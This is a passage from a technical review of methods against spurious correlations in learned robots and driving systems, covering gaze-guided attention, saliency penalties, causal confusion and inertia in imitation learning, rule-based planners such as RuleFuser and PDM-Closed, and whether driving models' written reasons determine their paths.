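Recent work often replaces hand-drawn masks with human gaze. In *GazeAct*, Pani, Yuan and colleagues (2026) recorded the eye movements of 20 people as they steered a robot through 40 tasks, such as placing a cup on a plate. They then trained models that turn images and instructions into robot movements. An extra loss pulls each model's attention, the weights it gives to different parts of the image, towards where the operator looked.

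They also tested other targets for the attention. On six tasks, the average success rate was 59.5 percent without guidance and 73.5 percent with real gaze. Two controls did worse than no guidance: spreading the attention evenly over the image gave 49.5 percent, and aiming it at the centre gave 55.5. The gain therefore depended on informative targets, although both controls are again easy to beat. A program that predicts eye-catching regions gave 67.2 percent, so more than half of the gain was possible without recording anyone's gaze. The result also depended heavily on the strength of the loss, since ten times the best value gave 58.0 percent, slightly less than no guidance.

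The gaze probably did not remove false rules. Over 18 tasks, the success rate rose from 55.8 to 66.8 percent in familiar conditions, and from 40.3 to 50.3 percent when the researchers moved objects, changed their appearance or added distractors. The gap between the two conditions did not shrink. Gaze seems to have made the robots better at the tasks in general without making them less dependent on familiar surroundings.

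Other gaze studies use controls for different purposes. *Gaze-Regularized Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) compares attention maps after training with real, uniform and perturbed gaze. *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* (2026) includes a stricter control that shuffles real eye fixations between images. Fixations matched to their own images brought a model's attention closer to people's than shuffled ones did. This shows that the model learned from the content of the fixations, but not that it relied less on any shortcut.

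### Better maps, similar behaviour

A penalty on gradients can fall to zero while the network still relies on the feature it targets. Suppose a patch adds 3 to a class score whenever its brightness exceeds 0.2, however bright it is. At a brightness of 0.8, a slight change in brightness doesn't affect the score, so the gradient and the penalty are both zero. Yet removing the patch would lower the score by 3. This is one reason why intervening on the input gives better evidence of reliance than a saliency map.

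Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, tested losses that act on a network's gradient map, using pictures of clothing pasted onto photographs. The false cue was a coloured patch, the type of background or a tint over the whole image. The losses raised the share of the map's weight that fell on the clothing by up to 14 percentage points on average. They raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points on images where the link between cue and label had been broken.

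Training on additional copies that showed only the clothing worked better, with average gains of up to 4.8 points. It helped most against patches and strongly correlated backgrounds, and less against tints, which remain on the clothing after the background is removed. The researchers chose the strength of each loss by accuracy on the shifted test, so all these gains are probably a little high. They did not test random guidance, and they left deliberately uninformative guidance to future work. Without such a control, the 1.6-point gain could easily be a side effect of the extra loss.

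Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025) agree in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* that saliency is an unreliable signal to optimise. Their loss also makes the explanations more robust, and they report 20 percent fewer test errors than with earlier methods.

An explanation map that improves more than the network's behaviour could mislead users. Schramowski and colleagues showed 106 people a simulated program whose accuracy rose to 100 percent. Trust grew significantly when the program gave no explanations or correct ones, but not when its explanations pointed to a wrong rule. People evidently consider explanations when deciding whether to trust a program, so a penalty that corrects only the map could remove a justified warning.

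### Finding the cue and drawing the masks

All these masks require someone to know what is irrelevant. To search for unknown cues, Ross and colleagues suggest training a network, masking the pixels with the largest gradients, training another network and repeating. An expert then chooses among the networks. On the digits with grey squares, the second network already reached normal accuracy. But the expert still has to recognise the sound rule, and participants in the study by Adebayo and colleagues found this hard.

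Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut-Resistant CAM Distillation for Long-Tailed Recognition*, try to avoid the need for masks drawn by people. They observe that a network may recognise a rare class, such as speedboats, by the sea around it, while its maps for common classes usually highlight the object. For each image of a rare class, their method combines the maps of the most likely common classes and trains the network to match the result. It gives more weight to maps that are smooth and concentrated in one place. This should help against a background of open water, but the method could also favour a parked car or a coloured patch, since these are compact too.

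Some masks take much more work to make than others. Rieger and colleagues found their patches with a simple colour rule, but the rule looked for colours unlike typical white skin, so it would need changing for patients with other skin tones. They also warn that wrong explanations will produce a wrong model. For robots and driving, *AutoFocus-IL* (2025) replaces human marks with maps from a vision-language model, because marking images by hand is expensive and error-prone. *GABRIL* (2025) uses gaze, which people produce anyway while doing a task.

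The Cityscapes annotations already include masks for parked cars, so developers would need no new labels to penalise a network when its pavement score depends on car pixels. The control would need no new labels either, because they could move the same outlines to random places in the images.

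## Do behavioural and traffic rules help prediction and driving?

Traffic rules and knowledge of how people behave have made learned driving systems safer in some tests, especially in unfamiliar cities. It is much less clear whether they remove spurious correlations, because most studies that documented such correlations in driving did not try traffic rules as a remedy, and the studies that added traffic rules did not isolate a spurious correlation.

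A perception network only describes a scene, but a self-driving car also has to predict what other road users will do and decide how to drive. Developers often train networks for both tasks by imitation learning, in which a network learns to copy recorded human or expert driving.

### How copying creates false rules

Suppose a network learns to brake from recordings that show both the road and the dashboard. A dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes, so the network can predict braking almost perfectly from the light. On the road, it then fails to brake for a pedestrian, because the light stays off until the car is already braking. A network that cannot see the dashboard has to use the pedestrian as its cue instead, and it drives better. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives this example and uses the term "causal misidentification"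 for the mistake of treating an effect of the driver's actions as their cause.

Unlike a wrong pavement label, a driving decision changes the next image. The light depends on a competent driver's actions in the recordings but on the network's own actions in use, so the correlation no longer holds once the network is driving.

To test this, de Haan and colleagues added a false cue to simple control tasks and video games by including the previous action in the network's input. In Pong, the cue was a small number in the corner of the screen. The network given this cue predicted held-out expert actions better than one without it, but scored lower when it played. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) treats this tendency to repeat the previous action as a problem in its own right.

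They also cite a driving experiment by Wang and colleagues in the game Grand Theft Auto V. A network that received the car's past positions had a lower prediction error on held-out recordings than one that did not. But when driving, it went only about half as far as the other network and averaged 6.49 collisions, compared with 3.38. The collision counts varied widely, but the difference was in the same direction as in Pong.

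### A car that stays stopped

A car that waits 30 seconds at a red light records 300 frames at ten frames a second. The right action is to stay still in 299 of them, so the rule "if the speed is zero, do not accelerate" is right 99.7 percent of the time and fails only when the light changes. A network that follows this rule may never start again, because not accelerating keeps the speed at zero.

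Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, call this the inertia problem. They trained networks on 10 or 100 hours of driving by an expert program in one simulated town. The table shows how often the networks reached their destination on streets without traffic and how often they ran out of time. The timeouts include cars that stopped and never moved again.

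| Test conditions | Arrived, 10 hours | Arrived, 100 hours | Timed out, 10 hours | Timed out, 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training town and weather | 97% | 96% | 1% | 2% |
| New town | 66% | 72% | 13% | 8% |
| New town and weather | 91% | 55% | 4% | 42% |

The extra data came from the same town, so it added many examples of waiting but little variety. The table alone is fairly weak evidence, because retraining a network with a different random seed changed the results a lot, and more data helped somewhat in the new town with familiar weather. But the share of failures due to inertia, averaged over four training runs, also rose with the amount of data.

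Hiding the speed would remove the cue, but the network needs it to decide how hard to brake or accelerate. Codevilla and colleagues kept the speed input and trained the network to predict the speed from the image as well, which encourages it to detect visual evidence such as free space and traffic lights. Some cars still got stuck, but the change raised the success rate in the new town and weather from 66 to 90 percent on empty streets, and only from 54 to 56 percent in regular traffic.

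### Good scores without looking at the road

Many researchers evaluate planners in open-loop tests, which compare a planned path with the path that a human driver took in a recording. In a closed-loop test, the planner controls a car, usually in a simulator, so its actions affect the situations it faces next. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) note in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* that causally confused networks typically do well in open-loop tests and badly in closed-loop tests.

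A planner can score well on an open-loop test even with no view of the road. In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained a small network called Ego-MLP on the car's speed, acceleration, heading and navigation command, with no camera images. They compared it on nuScenes with UniAD and VAD, two much more complex planners that use cameras.

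| Planner | Average distance from human path | Collisions | Paths that hit a kerb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on at current speed | 0.83 m | 1.08% | 8.62% |
| Ego-MLP | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |
| UniAD, with the car's own motion | 0.46 m | 0.37% | 1.59% |
| VAD, with the car's own motion | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| The same, with blank camera images | 0.46 m | 0.54% | 3.71% |
| VAD, cameras only | 1.25 m | 1.09% | 3.82% |

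Blank images made VAD's perception fail completely but increased its path error by only 9 cm. When the researchers instead set the input speed to zero, VAD planned almost no movement and the error rose to 6.16 m. Together, these results show that VAD relied far more on the car's own motion than on the images. The second result alone would not show a fault, because a good plan should depend on speed.

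The dataset makes this possible because the car drives straight ahead in 73.9 percent of it. This imbalance can also hide the value of domain knowledge. When Li and colleagues trained a simple camera-based planner to recognise map features such as road boundaries, its collision rate fell from 2.25 to 0.78 percent in turns but rose from 0.40 to 0.91 percent on straight roads. Because turns are rare, the overall rate rose.

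*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) calls these problems "a standing hazard of imitation learning rather than a solved problem". Each has needed its own remedy, and no remedy has been shown to work on any of the others. The general alternative is to let the network drive and ask an expert what it should have done in the situations it gets into, but this is expensive.

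### Turning a driving rule into a number

To use a behavioural rule in training or planning, developers need to measure how well a path obeys it over time. Signal temporal logic (STL) does this with operators such as "always" and "eventually". For example, a rule that a car must always stay three seconds behind the vehicle in front requires, at every time t,

d(t) − 3v(t) ≥ 0

where d is the gap in metres and v the speed in metres per second. The left side is the margin at time t. The rule's robustness is the smallest margin over the whole path. It is positive if the car always keeps its distance and negative if it ever gets too close.

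At 15 m/s, or 54 km/h, the required gap is 45 m. If the actual gap, measured once a second, is 50, 47, 42 and then 46 m, the margins are 5, 2, −3 and 1 m. The robustness is the smallest margin, −3 m, so the car has broken the rule.

That may be unfair if another driver cut in. A more lenient rule gives the car two seconds to restore the gap. "Eventually" takes the largest margin in each two-second window, and "always" then takes the smallest of these. If the gap stays at 46 m from then on, the robustness is 1 m and the car has obeyed the rule.

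Because robustness changes gradually with the path, gradient descent can increase it. In the strict version, one more metre of gap at the worst moment raises robustness by 1 m, and driving 1 m/s slower at that moment raises it by 3 m. Changes at other moments have no effect, much as the Gödel penalty in the ROAD-R experiments adjusts only one label at a time.

### Crossing a solid line

Traffic rules sometimes conflict. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *KI-Wissen* describes a deer on a road where a solid centre line forbids overtaking. A car may have to cross the line to avoid the deer. A rulebook handles such conflicts by ranking the rules, and the car may break a lower-ranked rule if that is the only way to obey a higher-ranked one.

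Suppose a rulebook ranks avoiding collisions first, not crossing the solid line second and making progress third. If a deer jumps out too close for the car to stop, the best option is to cross into an empty oncoming lane. If the car can stop in time, stopping ranks higher, which is sensible for a deer that will soon walk away. But behind a broken-down lorry, the same ranking would make the car wait indefinitely.

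Swapping the second and third rules would get the car past the lorry, but it would then also cross solid lines to overtake slow cyclists. Ranking the rules is therefore not enough, and developers also need to add an exception, such as when a stationary obstacle blocks the lane and the oncoming lane is clear. The car then depends on its perception network to recognise a blocked lane. If the network mistakes a queue at a traffic light for parked vehicles, the car will follow its rules correctly and pull out into the oncoming lane.

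### What the law requires and what drivers do

Bogdoll, Nekolla and colleagues (2022), in *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior*, measured how closely drivers keep a three-second gap and obey the speed limit in the Waymo Open Motion dataset. The dataset contains more than 100,000 recordings, each 20 seconds long, from six US cities. For distance, they divided the actual gap by the required gap, so a driver who needs 9 m and leaves 8.5 m scores 0.94. Anyone who leaves enough space scores 1. For speed, they divided the limit by the actual speed, again with a maximum of 1.

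The average score was 0.867 for distance and 0.967 for speed. Just over half of the drivers always kept their distance, and more than 60 percent of the speed scores were perfect. Speed scores below 0.75, which mean driving more than a third above the limit, were rare.

The distance result does not show that nearly half of the drivers broke the law. German law requires enough space to stop if the vehicle in front brakes suddenly. Bogdoll and colleagues represented this requirement with the three-second rule, which is only a recommended practice in the US. Errors in the dataset's vehicle positions also produced some of the lowest scores.

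Even so, the study shows why developers need to treat a car's own behaviour differently from its predictions of others. A planner that copies these drivers will learn to follow too closely, and a distance rule could correct that. But a predictor that assumes everyone obeys the same rule will be wrong about many of the surrounding cars. For a similar reason, ROAD-R leaves out the rule that pedestrians use crossings.

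### Rules as a prior on predictions

One way to allow for exceptions is to make a rule the network's starting assumption, which recorded behaviour can then override. Schlauch, Klein and Wirth (2022), in *Informed Priors for Knowledge Integration in Trajectory Prediction*, did this with the rule that vehicles usually stay on the road. Their network, based on an earlier one called CoverNet, chooses among 415 possible paths. It first learns from maps which of these paths stay within the drivable area. This gives a probability distribution over the network's weights, which serves as the prior when the network learns from real journeys. Training maximises

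(average log-probability of the recorded paths) − β × (distance from the prior)

where β sets the strength of the prior and the distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. The more recordings there are, the less the prior matters.

The probabilistic training could improve predictions by itself, so the researchers also tested it without the map knowledge. The table gives the average distance in metres between the most likely predicted path and the real one.

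| Recordings used | Standard network | Probabilistic, no map knowledge | Probabilistic, with map knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4.77 | 4.13 | 3.99 |
| 50% | 5.47 | 4.61 | 4.30 |
| 10% | 6.37 | 6.03 | 5.51 |

With all the recordings, the probabilistic method accounted for 0.64 m of the improvement and the knowledge for 0.14 m. With a tenth of the recordings, the method accounted for 0.34 m and the knowledge for 0.52 m. Scrambled maps would have been a stricter control.

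*Informed Spectral Normalized Gaussian Processes for Trajectory Prediction* (Schlauch, Wirth and Klein, 2024), a later paper, used a probabilistic method that needs less computation and tested networks in cities they were not trained on. For a network trained in Boston, map knowledge reduced the error from 4.62 to 4.50 m in Boston and from 4.94 to 4.82 m in Singapore. The gap between the cities stayed at 0.32 m, so the knowledge made predictions slightly better in both cities but did not make the network less dependent on Boston. For networks trained in Singapore, Miami or Palo Alto, it changed the error in other cities by no more than 0.02 m.

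Neither paper tested a specific false cue. The rule could probably correct errors from a cue that leads to off-road predictions. It would not correct a wrong prediction that a waiting car will keep waiting, because the predicted path stays on the road.

### Combining rules with a learned planner

*RuleFuser* (Patrikar, Veer et al., 2024) gives the rules more influence in unfamiliar situations. It generates a set of possible paths and scores each against a ranked list of seven rules written in STL. The first rule is to avoid collisions, followed by staying on the drivable area, obeying traffic lights and keeping to the speed limit. The last three concern making progress and following the route.

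The system turns the scores into a probability pₖ for each path k. A neural network separately estimates nₖ, the amount of evidence for that path in the training data. The combined probability is

(N pₖ + nₖ) / (N + Σⱼ nⱼ)

where N sets how much evidence the rules are worth. Suppose N is 100, and the rules give path A 90 percent and path B 10 percent. In a familiar scene, the network might find 300 units of evidence for A and 700 for B. Path B then wins with 710/1,100, or 65 percent. In an unfamiliar scene with only 3 and 7 units, path A wins with 93/110, or 85 percent.

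The researchers trained the system in one city and tested it in another.

| Cities | Planner | Collisions | Leaves the road | Distance from human path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston to Singapore | Imitation only | 0.59% | 0.45% | 0.76 m |
| | Rules only | 0.36% | 0.01% | 1.08 m |
| | Combined | 0.34% | 0.01% | 0.96 m |
| Singapore to Boston | Imitation only | 1.05% | 0.15% | 0.57 m |
| | Rules only | 1.12% | 0.03% | 1.04 m |
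| | Combined | 0.90% | 0.03% | 0.85 m |

The combined planner was the safest in both directions. In Boston, the rule-based planner alone had more collisions than imitation, because it assumed that other vehicles would keep a constant speed. Sometimes it moved off too slowly and a recorded car drove into it from behind. The test was open-loop, so the recorded car could not brake as a real driver might have.

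Traffic keeps to the left in Singapore and to the right in Boston, and the cities also differ in traffic density and road layout. The test therefore shows that rules help when the surroundings change a lot, but not which spurious correlations they corrected, if any.

The rule about making progress directly opposes the inertia problem. But a car waiting at a traffic light is one of the most familiar scenes in the training data, so the network would probably produce enough evidence for staying put to outweigh the rule. The estimate of familiarity is also imperfect. Total evidence fell by about two thirds from Boston to Singapore, but only by a fifth in the other direction, where the safety gain was also smaller.

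### Planners built from rules

Rules can also do nearly all of the driving. The *Intelligent Driver Model* (IDM) is a standard formula for following the car ahead at a safe distance. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (2023) extends it into a planner called PDM-Closed, which considers several possible plans and chooses the one with the best expected outcome. On nuPlan, a benchmark of real driving situations, PDM-Closed scored 92 to 93 in closed-loop tests, compared with 76 to 77 for IDM. PDM-Closed's open-loop score was only 42, so it drove well without driving much like a human. This is the opposite of causal confusion, in which a model imitates human driving closely but drives badly.

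PDM-Hybrid, a version with a learned component, won the 2023 nuPlan challenge against 24 other teams. According to *End-To-End Planning of Autonomous Driving in Industry and Academia* (2024), the learned part adjusts only the distant points of the path, so it has little effect on the driving. It mainly helps the planner match human paths in the open-loop test. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which describes the benchmark, concludes that learned planners needed additional processing to drive well in closed-loop tests.

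These results are three years old, and learned planners have probably improved since. They also provide little evidence about false rules in perception, because nuPlan gives planners the positions of other road users, so they don't have to interpret camera images. PDM-Closed can't learn the inertia problem from recordings, but it would still rely on whatever output it received from a perception network.

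### Final checks and rewards

A final check that considers only one rule can make a plan worse in other ways. UniAD has an optional last step that moves its planned path away from other road users but has no rule about staying on the road. Li and colleagues found that this step lowered the collision rate from 0.62 to 0.51 percent but raised the share of paths that hit a kerb from 1.72 to 7.83 percent. A ranked rulebook could prevent this if it includes every rule that matters.

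Rewards work differently because they depend on what happens when the network itself drives. A rule that keeps the car stopped looks almost perfect when tested on the recordings, but a car that never restarts in a simulator gets no reward for progress.

De Haan and colleagues tested a remedy that uses this difference. They trained one network that can run with any combination of its inputs switched off, let it act with different combinations, and estimated how much each input contributed to the reward. In two simple control tasks, the method kept the true causes and dropped the planted cue, the previous action, after a few dozen attempts. In Pong, it did about as well as a comparable network that had never seen the number on the screen.

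This is the best evidence in this area that a stated goal can remove a false cue, because the researchers knew exactly what the cue was. But the goal was a game score, not a traffic rule, and they had not yet tried the method on realistic driving. The method also has to let the network make mistakes, so using it for anything as dangerous as driving requires a good simulator.

### What KI Wissen demonstrated

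KI Wissen ("AI Knowledge") was a German research project on building traffic law, physics and social norms into networks for automated driving. Continental's *‘KI Wissen’ Ends With Final Event in Frankfurt* (2024) gives its budget as more than 25 million euros and lists 15 partners, although Fraunhofer FOKUS counts 16. The project began in January 2021, and the partners presented their results in March 2024. They filed 17 patents, 13 of them from Continental, and tested their methods on three use cases.

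fortiss' *Case study KI Wissen* claims that the project significantly improved safety, data efficiency and interpretability, but gives no figures. e:fs TechHub's *KI Wissen* describes a causal model for tracing the reasons behind wrong decisions, which the company evaluated on lane changes. Its summary gives no figures either.

The two project-funded papers by Schlauch and colleagues do contain measurements. In the first, a network with map knowledge matched the standard one using half as many recordings. The probabilistic network without map knowledge also did so, with an error of 4.61 m compared with 4.77 m, so map knowledge doesn't explain all of the improvement. The papers support the narrower claim that knowledge helps when recordings are scarce, but they don't test whether it removes false rules.

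### Driving models that explain themselves

Newer driving models use language models to bring in general knowledge without hand-written rules. Li, Bai and colleagues argue in *Towards Knowledge-driven Autonomous Driving* (2023) that this knowledge should help in situations missing from the training data, just as someone who has seen an ostrich in a zoo would recognise one on a road. This is plausible, but they argue for it rather than test it.

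Some of these models, such as Nvidia's Alpamayo-R1 from 2025, generate written reasons before they plan a path. If the stated reasons determined the path, developers could find false rules by reading them. For example, the reason "I am stopped, so I will stay stopped" would reveal the inertia problem.

The evidence suggests that a model's stated reasons do not always determine its path. In the *Drive the Thoughts* tests described earlier, most of the unsafe paths contradicted the stated reasoning, so something else must have shaped at least those paths. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* reports that changing the written instructions also has little effect on related models that control robots. It cites one explanation, that the large amount of visual input overrides the few words of the instruction. This is only indirect evidence about driving, because an instruction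 is different from a model's own reasoning.

Agreement between a model's stated reasons and its planned path wouldn't show that the model acts on those reasons either. A model could use the car's speed of zero to produce both the sentence "I am waiting for the red light" and a path that stays put, and the two would match even if the light were green. Training a model to make its reasons and actions agree has the same weakness, because the model can change its explanation to fit the path.

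Interventions would be more informative. Researchers could replace "the light is red" with "the light is green" in the model's reasoning and see whether the car moves off. They could also change the light in the image while keeping the speed at zero, and check whether both the explanation and the path change.
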